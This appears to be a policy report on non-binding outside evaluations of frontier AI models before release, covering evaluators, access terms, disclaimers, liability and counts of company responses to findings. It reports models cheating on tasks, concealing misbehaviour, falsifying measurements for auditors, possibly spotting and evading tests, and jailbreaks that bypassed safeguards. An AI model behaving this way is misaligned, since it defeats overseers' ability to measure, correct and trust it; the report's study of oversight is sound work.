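# Non-binding outside evaluations of frontier AI systems before release: their influence on decisions and liability

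## What outside evaluators do before a release, and who decides

Before a company releases a frontier AI system (a general-purpose AI model, with the software around it, at or near the highest capability of its time), it often lets outsiders test it. These outside evaluators can be any government institute, non-profit, company or academic group that did not build the system. They look for dangerous abilities, such as helping with hacking or biological weapons, for weak safeguards, and for behaviour nobody asked for, such as lying to the user. They report their findings to the developer and may advise it on how to respond. The developer then decides what to do. The advice is non-binding, meaning the developer is legally free to disregard it.

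Participation in outside evaluations is also mostly voluntary. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). No law requires third-party tests, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends them, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

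### The main evaluators

The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests whether models can help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, whether they can act without supervision, and whether their safeguards are weak. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives it no regulatory role and no responsibility for release decisions. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model. It depends on the goodwill of developers and of the US government. Politico reported that in September 2026 the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, when the administration dropped the request, according to a Telegraph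 report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It also began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. In May 2026 it still lacked permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, but five large developers had agreed to show it models before release. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

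Three private organisations are often mentioned. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, especially AI research. Apollo Research, a British firm, specialises in detecting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal its developer did not intend. SecureBio, another non-profit, tests what models can do in biology, and examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom, speaking to NPR, estimated that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

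### A test from agreement to release

A test starts with an agreement on access and confidentiality. In the United States, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework for such agreements. Under the order, a developer may give the government access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The period therefore ends when selected partners first get the model, which may be well before the public does. The White House finalised the framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

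Evaluators do much of their work before they receive the model. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) published before it changed its name, describes how AISI writes and approves its experiments, and even a draft report, in advance. Time is short once a release is near, and this preparation lets staff start testing as soon as the model arrives. Only the final prompts and technical settings have to wait until then.

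The developer then gives access to a snapshot, a version of the model saved during training. AISI asks for both the version the company means to release and a "helpful only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off. Testers need this access because refusals hide what a model can do. A model that refuses to explain how to attack a power grid may still be able to, and someone may later find a way round the refusal. NIST reports that developers "frequently" supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. The snapshot may still differ from the model that customers eventually get. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model to gain time, but says that how similar the two would have to be is an open scientific question.

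The testing itself ranges from cheap to laborious. Automated question sets, which a second model marks against an expert's grading guide, cover a lot of ground quickly. In agent tests, the model gets tools and has to complete a task in several steps, for example finding a hidden "flag" inside a target computer system. In red teaming, experts spend time trying to get harmful help out of the model. The slowest method is the uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as a search engine. AISI sorted these into three tiers, with a worrying result in one setting off the next:

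- light, automated tests: a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting
- standard tests with manual work: one to two weeks
- elevated tests with full expert red teaming and possibly an uplift study: several weeks

AISI called this scheme its "ideal end state". Evaluating a model that raised concern at every tier could easily take longer than the 30 days in the American order.

The evaluator then reports privately to the developer. AISI wants time to share its results before deployment, while they can still affect the release decision. The public may never see the report. NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency on testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

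The company's own staff run the process that the report feeds into. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes the usual two stages. Internal teams first check whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, such as substantial help towards a biological weapon. If it has, they add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can contribute at both stages, but the Forum states that they "do not replace" internal processes.

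At release, the developer usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. The card often includes outside evaluators' results but sometimes gives little detail about how they reached them. Some evaluators also publish their own full reports. When they do not, readers have only the developer's account of their findings.

### Finding, recommendation, certification, approval

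An evaluator's result can carry four different kinds of weight, and a recent AISI test helps distinguish them. In December 2026 the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, a simulated attack on the computer network of a fictional company with sensitive research. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, the model needed just over five hours and no human help to solve the test, which had taken five months to build. The network had no human defenders, and the usual safeguards against helping with attacks were absent. This report is a finding, a statement of what a test showed. AISI added that the result was "a floor, not a ceiling", which helps readers interpret the finding but is not advice to OpenAI.

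The rest of the example is invented. Suppose AISI had recommended that OpenAI hold the model back until a filter reliably blocked such attacks. OpenAI could still have released the model immediately, because the recommendation would not have been binding.

Suppose instead that AISI had tested the model with the filter in place and declared that it met a published security standard, so that banks and hospitals could buy it with confidence. That would be a certification, a formal statement that a system meets a standard, which others are invited to rely on. AISI has avoided this role. Its founding paper rules out designating any system "safe", and the institute later judged the science "too nascent" for outside tests to give that kind of assurance.

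Binding approval would mean that OpenAI could not lawfully release the model until AISI agreed. Britain has no such rule, and section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 expressly withholds authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance in the United States. The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 10 November 2026, would come close to binding approval. It would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying a model, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

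Governments can also stop a model with a binding order. In the weeks before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government, AISI, private organisations and internal teams spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, and none found a method that broadly unlocked the model's cyber capabilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department nevertheless barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 without an export licence, and Anthropic had to switch both off for everybody. The department withdrew the controls in a letter of 30 June, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). The episode may affect how developers treat advice from federal testers. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider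 the effect on industry compliance, and a developer could reasonably take a suggestion from CAISI more seriously than the same one from a non-profit, because CAISI is part of the department that issued the order.

### What advice can change, and why influence is hard to prove

A developer that takes advice seriously has several ways to act on it.

- It can stop or delay the release. Apollo Research advised this in 2025 for an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.
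- It can retrain the model. The result is a new version, which the original findings may no longer describe.
- It can add or strengthen a safeguard, for instance by closing off a particular attack that testers used to get harmful answers.
- It can narrow access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a select group of companies, and the reason it gave was the strength of the model's hacking abilities.
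- It can disclose the finding in the system card and change nothing else.

Outsiders cannot tell from a restricted release like that of Mythos Preview whether an evaluator urged the restrictions or the company had already planned them. To credit the advice, they would need to know what the developer would have done without it, and any evidence of that is mostly in the company's internal records.

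When a company acts after an outside evaluator's warning, the warning may not be the reason. Developers run their own tests and may have found the problem first. One of the jobs that the Frontier Model Forum gives to outside evaluators is to repeat internal tests and confirm the results, and an evaluator who does that well will often report something the company already knows. When several testers are at work, as there were on Fable 5, it can also be impossible to tell whose report mattered. Timing doesn't settle the question, because developers repeatedly test and fix a system before release, so some fix will follow almost any report.

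It is just as easy to underestimate the influence of outside evaluations. An evaluator's advice may have decided a developer against releasing a model without the public ever learning of it. A developer that expects a strict test may also fix a weakness before testing begins, so the evaluator has an effect without reporting anything. AISI lists "incentivising best efforts at improving safety" among the uses of outside tests.

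The strongest public evidence of outside influence is therefore a specific change that a company has published and attributed to an outside finding. Even this can overstate or understate that influence, since companies choose what to publish and gain more from crediting an outsider's help than from admitting that they ignored a warning. Counts of problems found are weaker evidence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, which is a real achievement, but that count doesn't show how many of the findings changed a decision.

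### Who might be liable

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming a particular person or group. Drivers owe one to other people on the road. It is far less clear whether an organisation that tests an AI model owes one to the model's users, or to a stranger whom a criminal attacks with the model's help, because the organisation neither built nor released the model.

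Courts often hold the author of a statement liable only if the person suing relied on it, meaning that they acted on it because they believed it. For example, a hospital might buy a model after reading that outside testers found its safeguards sound. If the safeguards fail, the hospital will want to show that it relied on that finding. A patient who is harmed by the failure but never heard of the report cannot show reliance and would need another ground for a claim.

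A disclaimer limits what a report claims, who may rely on it, or its author's liability. AISI's refusal to call any system "safe" works partly as a disclaimer, whatever its exact legal force.

Outside evaluations raise two questions about liability: whether a person who suffers harm can sue the evaluator, and whether the evaluator's advice changes the developer's own risk of losing a lawsuit or paying a penalty. A developer could cite a favourable report as evidence that it took care, while an injured person could cite a warning the developer did not act on as evidence that it knew of the danger.

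Disclaimers affect some of these uses more than others. If a report has a disclaimer against relying on it, a buyer will find it harder to blame the evaluator, and the developer will find it harder to use the report as proof of safety. The disclaimer does much less to weaken the report as evidence that the developer was warned, because a developer that has read a recommendation to delay a release knows about the problem despite the disclaimer.

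## What evaluators' and companies' documents promise and disclaim

In February 2024, three months after its launch, the AI Safety Institute (2024) published a description of its approach to evaluations that limited what readers could conclude from its tests. The institute repeated that it was "not a regulator", did not label systems "safe" and was not responsible for release decisions. It added that its tests were not comprehensive, that it gave feedback "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy", and that its work was only a "secondary check".

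### Five types of disclaimer

Disclaimers in this field fall into five types, and a single document often contains several of them.

- Limits of scope restrict what a result covers. AISI called its evaluations "preliminary" and said that they measured capabilities in specific areas.
- A refusal to certify tells readers not to treat a test as a seal of approval. The AI Security Institute's judgement that the science is "too nascent" is an example.
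- Some evaluators expressly leave the decision to the developer, as AISI did when it denied responsibility for releases.
- A denial of reliance tells other people not to depend on the evaluator's work. In June 2026 METR (2026) warned that the public should not treat its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as robust formal oversight.
- An exclusion of liability limits or bars claims against the evaluator. An indemnity has a similar purpose: one party promises to cover the other's losses, for instance if a customer sues.

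Evaluators publish the first four types themselves. Exclusions of liability and indemnities normally go in the access agreement between the evaluator and the developer, which the public doesn't see. AISI's refusal to give warranties comes close to an exclusion, but a warranty is a promise that something is true, and declining to make one doesn't rule out a claim for damages. A court might not give effect to either kind of term.

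The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) announced that it had advised METR on the agreements for a risk assessment of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The announcement describes METR's access to models and the reports it wrote, but mentions no terms on liability. An outsider therefore can't tell whether METR would have to compensate a developer for a mistaken report, or whether a developer would pay METR's costs if a member of the public sued.

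### Scope limits in current reports

A scope limit can take away most of a headline result. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

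| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR said it did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for managing severe risks. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but someone who reads only the conclusion won't know that METR's own measurement had largely failed or that some of the remaining evidence came from OpenAI.

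In July 2026, Apollo Research reported that it had found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints (*Scheming research*). This finding is comparative, so if those models were dangerous, GPT-5.6 Sol could be just as dangerous and still get the same result.

Other limits come from the test environment. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in simulated scenarios where each model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company. They also examined whether the models could tell an evaluation from real use, because a model that can tell the difference might behave well only during the test.

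CAISI's caveats are harder to assess. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has a section on CAISI's cyber tests, alongside sections on tests by AISI and the security company Irregular. OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its system cards, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. So unless CAISI publishes its own account, its caveats reach the public only if OpenAI includes them.

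### Where outside advice goes inside a company

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that set out their danger thresholds and the corresponding safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lets developers choose when and how deeply to involve an outsider in this process. It advises them to provide "only the minimum information necessary".

The Forum wants advice from outsiders and lists "actionable recommendations" among the marks of an effective assessment. It suggests that reviewing a company's methods can produce specific proposals, such as extra test scenarios or better scoring rules. It also recommends repeated exchanges between reviewer and developer when the reviewer examines the whole argument for a model's safety. But it doesn't require the company to reply to recommendations, and it gives the reviewer no way to overrule the company.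 The Forum presents all this as a description of current and emerging practice, so its suggestions don't bind its members.

The three largest developers handle outside findings differently, according to the Future of Life Institute's late-2025 comparison. Anthropic received summaries of initial findings, tried to reproduce them, and compared them with its own investigations. OpenAI summarized the evaluator's main findings and let the evaluator check the summary for factual accuracy before release. Google DeepMind collected the testers' analyses and raw data, and its own experts then rated the severity of the possible harms and wrote the reports.

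In all three cases the recipient is the company's own staff. An evaluator that checks OpenAI's summary can correct mistakes in it, but that doesn't mean OpenAI will respond to its advice. The outside evaluators have even less visible influence at Google DeepMind, where the company's own experts judged how serious their findings were. The company also did not name the evaluators, so a reader who doubts its account doesn't know whom to ask.

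Some evaluators openly accept this supporting role. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, expected its analysis to help OpenAI "continue to deploy" models that lessen the risk of biological misuse. This is a sensible aim for an adviser, and in stating it SecureBio assumes that OpenAI will decide on deployment.

METR (2026) has also reviewed a company's reasoning, which is closer to the release decision than a capability test is. In May it published a review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for the review. METR released both its original review and an updated one, and recommended the original because it covered the report as METR had first received it. Readers can therefore compare an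 outsider's first and later judgements, which a system card rarely allows.

### Confidentiality and prior approval

The right to publish matters because an evaluator that cannot overrule a company can still criticise it in public. The Future of Life Institute compared the terms on which evaluators could do so:

| Developer | When an evaluator may publish |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | After company review and possible redaction |
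| OpenAI, tests on the released model | After release, without approval |
| OpenAI, tests before release | After company review, with prior approval to protect confidential information |
| xAI | After company review or possible redaction |
| Z.ai | After release, without approval |

The comparison gives no publication terms for Google DeepMind. Under OpenAI's two rules, outsiders who test a model early, when they might still influence the release decision, need OpenAI's approval to publish. They can write freely if they wait for the public version, but by then it is too late to influence the original decision.

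METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under the stricter rule. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR gave this as its reason for disclaiming reliance, so readers can learn something useful about the contract from the disclaimer.

METR obtained better terms for a broader pilot risk assessment, which covered AI agents that four developers used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the agreements gave the companies no right to approve the public report. The companies could still decide which of their non-public information METR could disclose. METR noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were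 left out without notice to readers. Although METR had more editorial independence than in earlier projects, it concluded that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

AISI keeps its detailed methods confidential because a company that knew the questions could prepare its model for them. It asks developers not to log its tests for the same reason. Its staff use code names internally for companies and individual testing exercises. In 2024 AISI would not say publicly which companies' models it had tested, as Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported. Some of this secrecy is necessary for a sound test, but it also prevents readers from judging how much the test covered.

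When OpenAI released GPT-5, Apollo Research published *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, a more detailed account of its tests than the system card gave. Apollo reported that GPT-5 deceived less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3, but would still submit falsified measurements to auditors or break explicit promises. Outsiders can check the company's summary against a report like this.

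### What OpenAI asks of evaluators

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) says that for an outside report to be useful, the evaluator should first state which claim the test can support: what a model can do under strong prompting, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it compares with other models.

The evaluator should describe the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and memory and controls how it works through a task. The evaluator should also report how much time and computing the model could use. The harness and these limits can both change the result considerably. When AISI raised the budget in a cyber test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. When performance is still rising like this, OpenAI wants the report to call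 the score a lower bound.

OpenAI also asks evaluators to look for five problems that can make a score misleading:

- cheating, in which the model gets credit without doing the task
- refusals that hide what the model can do
- contamination, in which the model already knows or can look up the answer
- broken tasks, such as one with a missing file
- sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms

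These checks can change a result a lot. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR removed the successes that came from cheating. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by telling it that a high score might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, which makes its good behaviour less reassuring.

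If evaluators follow these requests, readers will learn much more from their scope limits than from a general warning that results are "preliminary". The requests also don't serve only OpenAI's interests. The playbook cites AISI's discovery of a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got harmful cyber content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI uses the case to argue that safeguard tests should match the skill of a real attacker.

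However, the evaluators' obligations are more detailed than OpenAI's. OpenAI says it gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models and, where they need it, access to reasoning traces (records of the model's intermediate reasoning). It asks for at least one baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent. The playbook does not commit OpenAI to replying to findings, explaining why it rejected a recommendation or acting within a certain time. It also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, which is Apollo's speciality.

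### Whether a disclaimed test still reassures people

Critics of outside testing argue that the public hears "independent experts tested the model" and misses the caveats. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made a related complaint in *Safety first?* (May 2024), arguing that AISI's approach was failing to provide appropriate assurance that AI systems were safe. It called for legal powers to replace the voluntary arrangements.

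The *Progress Report* (2026) calls METR's Frontier Risk Report "the most rigorous independent assessment" of catastrophic AI risks to date. That claim and the warning about accountability can both be true, since earlier assessments may have been even weaker. But somebody who reads only the progress report will come away with more confidence than somebody who reads the caveats.

Evaluators can also reassure people by how they interpret results. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR considered it "reassuring" that OpenAI had detected and reported them, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* criticised how much of a brief summary METR gave to this argument. It added that the argument is complicated by Apollo's finding that GPT-5.6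 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. The newer model may notice tests less often, or it may notice them and not mention it.

METR warned that if future models show much less bad behaviour, they may have learned to evade detection, and that a traditional pre-release test cannot determine whether this has happened without deep access to a company's internal systems. I think this caveat considerably weakens the reassurance from such tests, because the main risk can remain unresolved whether a model shows many faults or few.

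Developers may release a model unless somebody stops them, and nobody has to show first that it is safe. Critics also argue that outside testing makes this burden of proof look acceptable, because evaluators have to find evidence of danger and a report that they found none serves as permission to proceed. AISI's refusal to call systems safe supports part of the argument, since a clean result shouldn't count as proof of safety if the best available tests cannot establish it.

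Evaluators reply that an imperfect test is better than the company's word alone. AISI argues that outsiders can verify companies' claims and help governments prepare for new capabilities. METR defends its limited arrangements as a way to develop outside assessment "without the additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship". Other defenders add that lawmakers will find it easier to require tests once organisations know how to run them.

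I think the burden-of-proof objection is stronger against governments than against evaluators. AISI and METR did not create the rule that lets developers release models without proving them safe, and it would remain if they stopped testing. They do control how prominently they present their caveats. METR put its most important caveat about GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's right to block certain conclusions, in a footnote. That is a weakness, although a note at the top did tell readers that OpenAI had to approve the post.

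There is some evidence that disclaimers reach readers. Days after AISI described its approach in 2024, the trade association techUK (2024) told its readers that the tests were not "stamps" of safety and that developers would decide on releases. Computer Weekly also reported that AISI did not use its results to designate systems as safe or unsafe. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, explained that AISI's results for GPT-5.5 came from a controlled environment and did not directly describe the public version. These are specialist publications, though, and their coverage doesn't show what most people remember. Experiments on disclosure are better evidence of this.

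### What the documents leave out about conduct

A company may have a contractual power and not use it. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol post would check for confidential information and would not involve approving its conclusions. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. Someone reading only the contract would expect more interference than METR reports. However, the informal understanding would have given METR little protection if OpenAI had changed its mind.

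An evaluator can also limit what it reports when no contract clause requires it, and a reader of the contracts would not know. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR admitted that its need for good relationships with companies affected some of its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies provide it with model access and tokens.

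Any company in METR's pilot could withdraw silently before it approved the use of its non-public information. Four companies appear in the report, but readers cannot tell whether another joined and left.

Companies' documents and survey answers are also limited evidence of how they treat evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's comparison rests partly on a survey of companies, which may treat evaluators better or worse than their answers suggest. Even if a company's framework doesn't require a reply to evaluators' recommendations, staff may discuss every one with the evaluator by phone. A written duty to reply wouldn't show that the evaluator's advice changed any release.

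## Counts of how companies responded to adverse findings

Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler collected the findings that outside evaluators had published and looked for changes that followed. Their paper, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Belfer Center at Harvard's Kennedy School published in November 2026, reports a documented response to only about one in seven of the serious findings. A documented response is a specific change that a company has published and attributed to an outside finding.

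### From 449 reports to 179 findings

The researchers started with 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Some findings aren't warnings and call for no response from the company, such as a test result showing that a new model is no better at hacking than the last one.

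The researchers therefore narrowed the set to 211 adverse findings, about 19% of the total. Each was an empirical result about a model or developer that readers could identify, and each described a possible hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. Outsiders can't check whether a company fixed a fault if they don't know whose model had it, but requiring identification can exclude serious results. For example, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, has found high risks in Chinese models, but most of its reported results are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

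Of the adverse findings, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. They found no specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response for 154 of these (86.0%), and found one for the other 25 (14.0%).

The study's abstract gives these totals but doesn't state the criteria for significant risk or break the totals down by company or date. One or two developers might account for most of the 25 responses, in which case the 14% figure would not describe most companies well.

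### What counted as a response

A response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. Suppose a university team publishes a prompt that gets a model to write working malware. The study counts a response if the company retrains its filter against such prompts and credits the team in its next system card, but not if it retrains the filter and says nothing. A statement that the company is always improving its safeguards would be too vague to count, and a filter that blocks only the team's exact wording might not be proportionate to the risk.

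Whether a response was proportionate is partly a matter of judgement, so a different team could have reached a somewhat different total. But it would have to reclassify 65 of the 154 findings to raise the response rate above half.

The study counts responses to findings, which may not come with recommendations, so 14% is not the rate at which companies follow recommendations. That rate could be higher, because a company given a recommendation knows what to do, or lower, because evaluators may save recommendations for problems that are expensive to fix.

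Companies also do not act on some findings because they think the evaluator is wrong. In October 2026 Common Sense Media, a media watchdog, rated ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk" after its researchers posed as teenagers and tested more than 4,000 prompts. Conversations of up to an hour about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders produced only a handful of alerts to the accounts registered as the parents'. OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). This product test came too late for the Belfer Center study, but it illustrates a problem with any such count, which would record "no response" whether OpenAI was right and may have had less to fix, or was wrong and dismissed a serious warning.

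### How private fixes could change the result

The biggest uncertainty is how many of the 154 findings companies addressed without disclosing it. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that evaluations can contribute to repeated rounds of testing and fixes before a developer decides on release. Companies may leave fixes made during these rounds out of the system card. They may also withhold details of how they fixed a security flaw so that attackers can't use them.

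Let *f* be the share of the 154 findings that companies fixed without public credit, either in secret or through a published change that did not mention the finding. The response rate is then:

(25 + 154*f*) / 179

| Share of the 154 fixed without credit (*f*) | Response rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14% |
| 1/4 | about 35% |
| 1/2 | 57% |
| 3/4 | 78% |
| 1 | 100% |

The overall rate would reach half if companies had quietly fixed about 42% of the other 154 findings, so the result is very sensitive to conduct that outsiders can't see. Sampling error matters much less. If the 179 findings were a random sample from a larger set, the 95% confidence interval around 14% would be about 10% to 20%.

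No public source measures *f*. It is probably well below 1, because a company that has fixed a publicly reported fault can easily look responsible by saying so. If the company says nothing, that is some evidence that it did nothing. The evidence is weaker if the company worries about admitting the fault or thinks its own staff found it first.

A recent government test shows how hard it is to tell whether a company fixed a problem without announcing it or did nothing. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for the US Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators spent less than 12 hours testing each one, bypassed the safeguards of all four and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack.

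*US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports the companies' replies. Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, described stronger protections since the tests. Google said that the GAO had used earlier models and pointed to continuing improvements. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. All four products may well be safer now, but as IBTimes UK describes the replies, no company credited the GAO with a particular change, so the replies would probably not meet the Belfer Center's definition.

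Independent evaluators could estimate *f* by running tests again, as OpenAI did. They could draw a random sample of the 154 findings and repeat the original tests on the companies' current models. If they repeated 40 tests and found that 10 of the faults had gone, they would estimate *f* at 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14% to 40%. The overall response rate would then lie between roughly 26% and 49%, a far narrower range than the table allows. Some faults might have disappeared only because a newer model replaced the old one, so the evaluators would also need to ask what had changed.

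Even a perfect estimate of *f* wouldn't measure the evaluators' influence, because the company may have found the fault first. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and classified 68% as internal. Suppose companies quietly fixed half of the 154 findings, outsiders prompted half of those fixes, and companies would have made 5 of the 25 credited changes anyway. Companies would then have fixed 57% of the serious faults, but outside findings would have caused fixes for only about 33% of them.

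A credited fix may also not work. For instance, AISI could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). More broadly, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. The 14% is therefore a minimum for public, credited responses, but the figure for fixes that work could be lower.

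### Findings before and after release

The Belfer Center study covers published findings about frontier models in general, and its abstract doesn't separate tests done before release from tests done afterwards. The timing matters because a company that learns of a fault before release can still delay the model. After release, the company can patch or restrict the model, but if it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded.

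The total of 25 responses to 179 findings does not show whether companies respond more often to findings made before release or after it. If 60 of the findings came from tests before release and 20 of the responses were to those findings, companies would have responded to 33% of findings before release and 4% afterwards. That would suggest that early access makes evaluators much more influential. If only 5 of the responses were to those 60 findings, the rates would be 8% and 17%, which would suggest that public exposure works better than private advice.

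The published findings are also selective. An evaluator may report a fault privately, see the developer fix it and never publish anything. Such successes are missing from the 1,120 findings, and no value of *f* can correct for this omission. Evaluators may also withhold unfixed vulnerabilities because publication would help attackers, which leaves failures out of the count. It is unclear which effect is larger.

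The meaning of a lack of response also depends on whether the model was tested with its safeguards on. If they were off, the developer may already have planned a filter for the danger the test revealed, so the finding may require no new change and the company may have none to credit to the test. A test with the safeguards on shows what still gets through, so a lack of response is more worrying.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) concluded that government agencies and other outside evaluators mainly tested models with safeguards already in place, possibly because they couldn't get versions without them. If that is true of most of the 179 findings, developers had fewer innocent reasons for not acting on them. But access later varied more. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI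 gave outside evaluators early snapshots of GPT-5 as well as candidates for the final release, and some evaluators could use versions without filters or without training to refuse harmful requests.

Companies have also had less time to respond to recent findings. A fault that an evaluator published in August 2026 had been public for at most about three months when the study came out. Companies may still fix some of these faults, but a lack of time doesn't excuse their silence about findings from 2023 or 2024.

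### How often governments took up findings

The Belfer Center researchers found that government policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, but only one case involved binding action. Policymakers can take up a finding without requiring anything of the company, so the 19% is a poor measure of how often evaluators cause a model to change.

The abstract doesn't identify the binding case. In June 2026, within the study's period, the US government forced Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, called this the first real global impact on a model provider. The shutdown was binding, but it counts as uptake of an outside finding only if such a finding prompted it.

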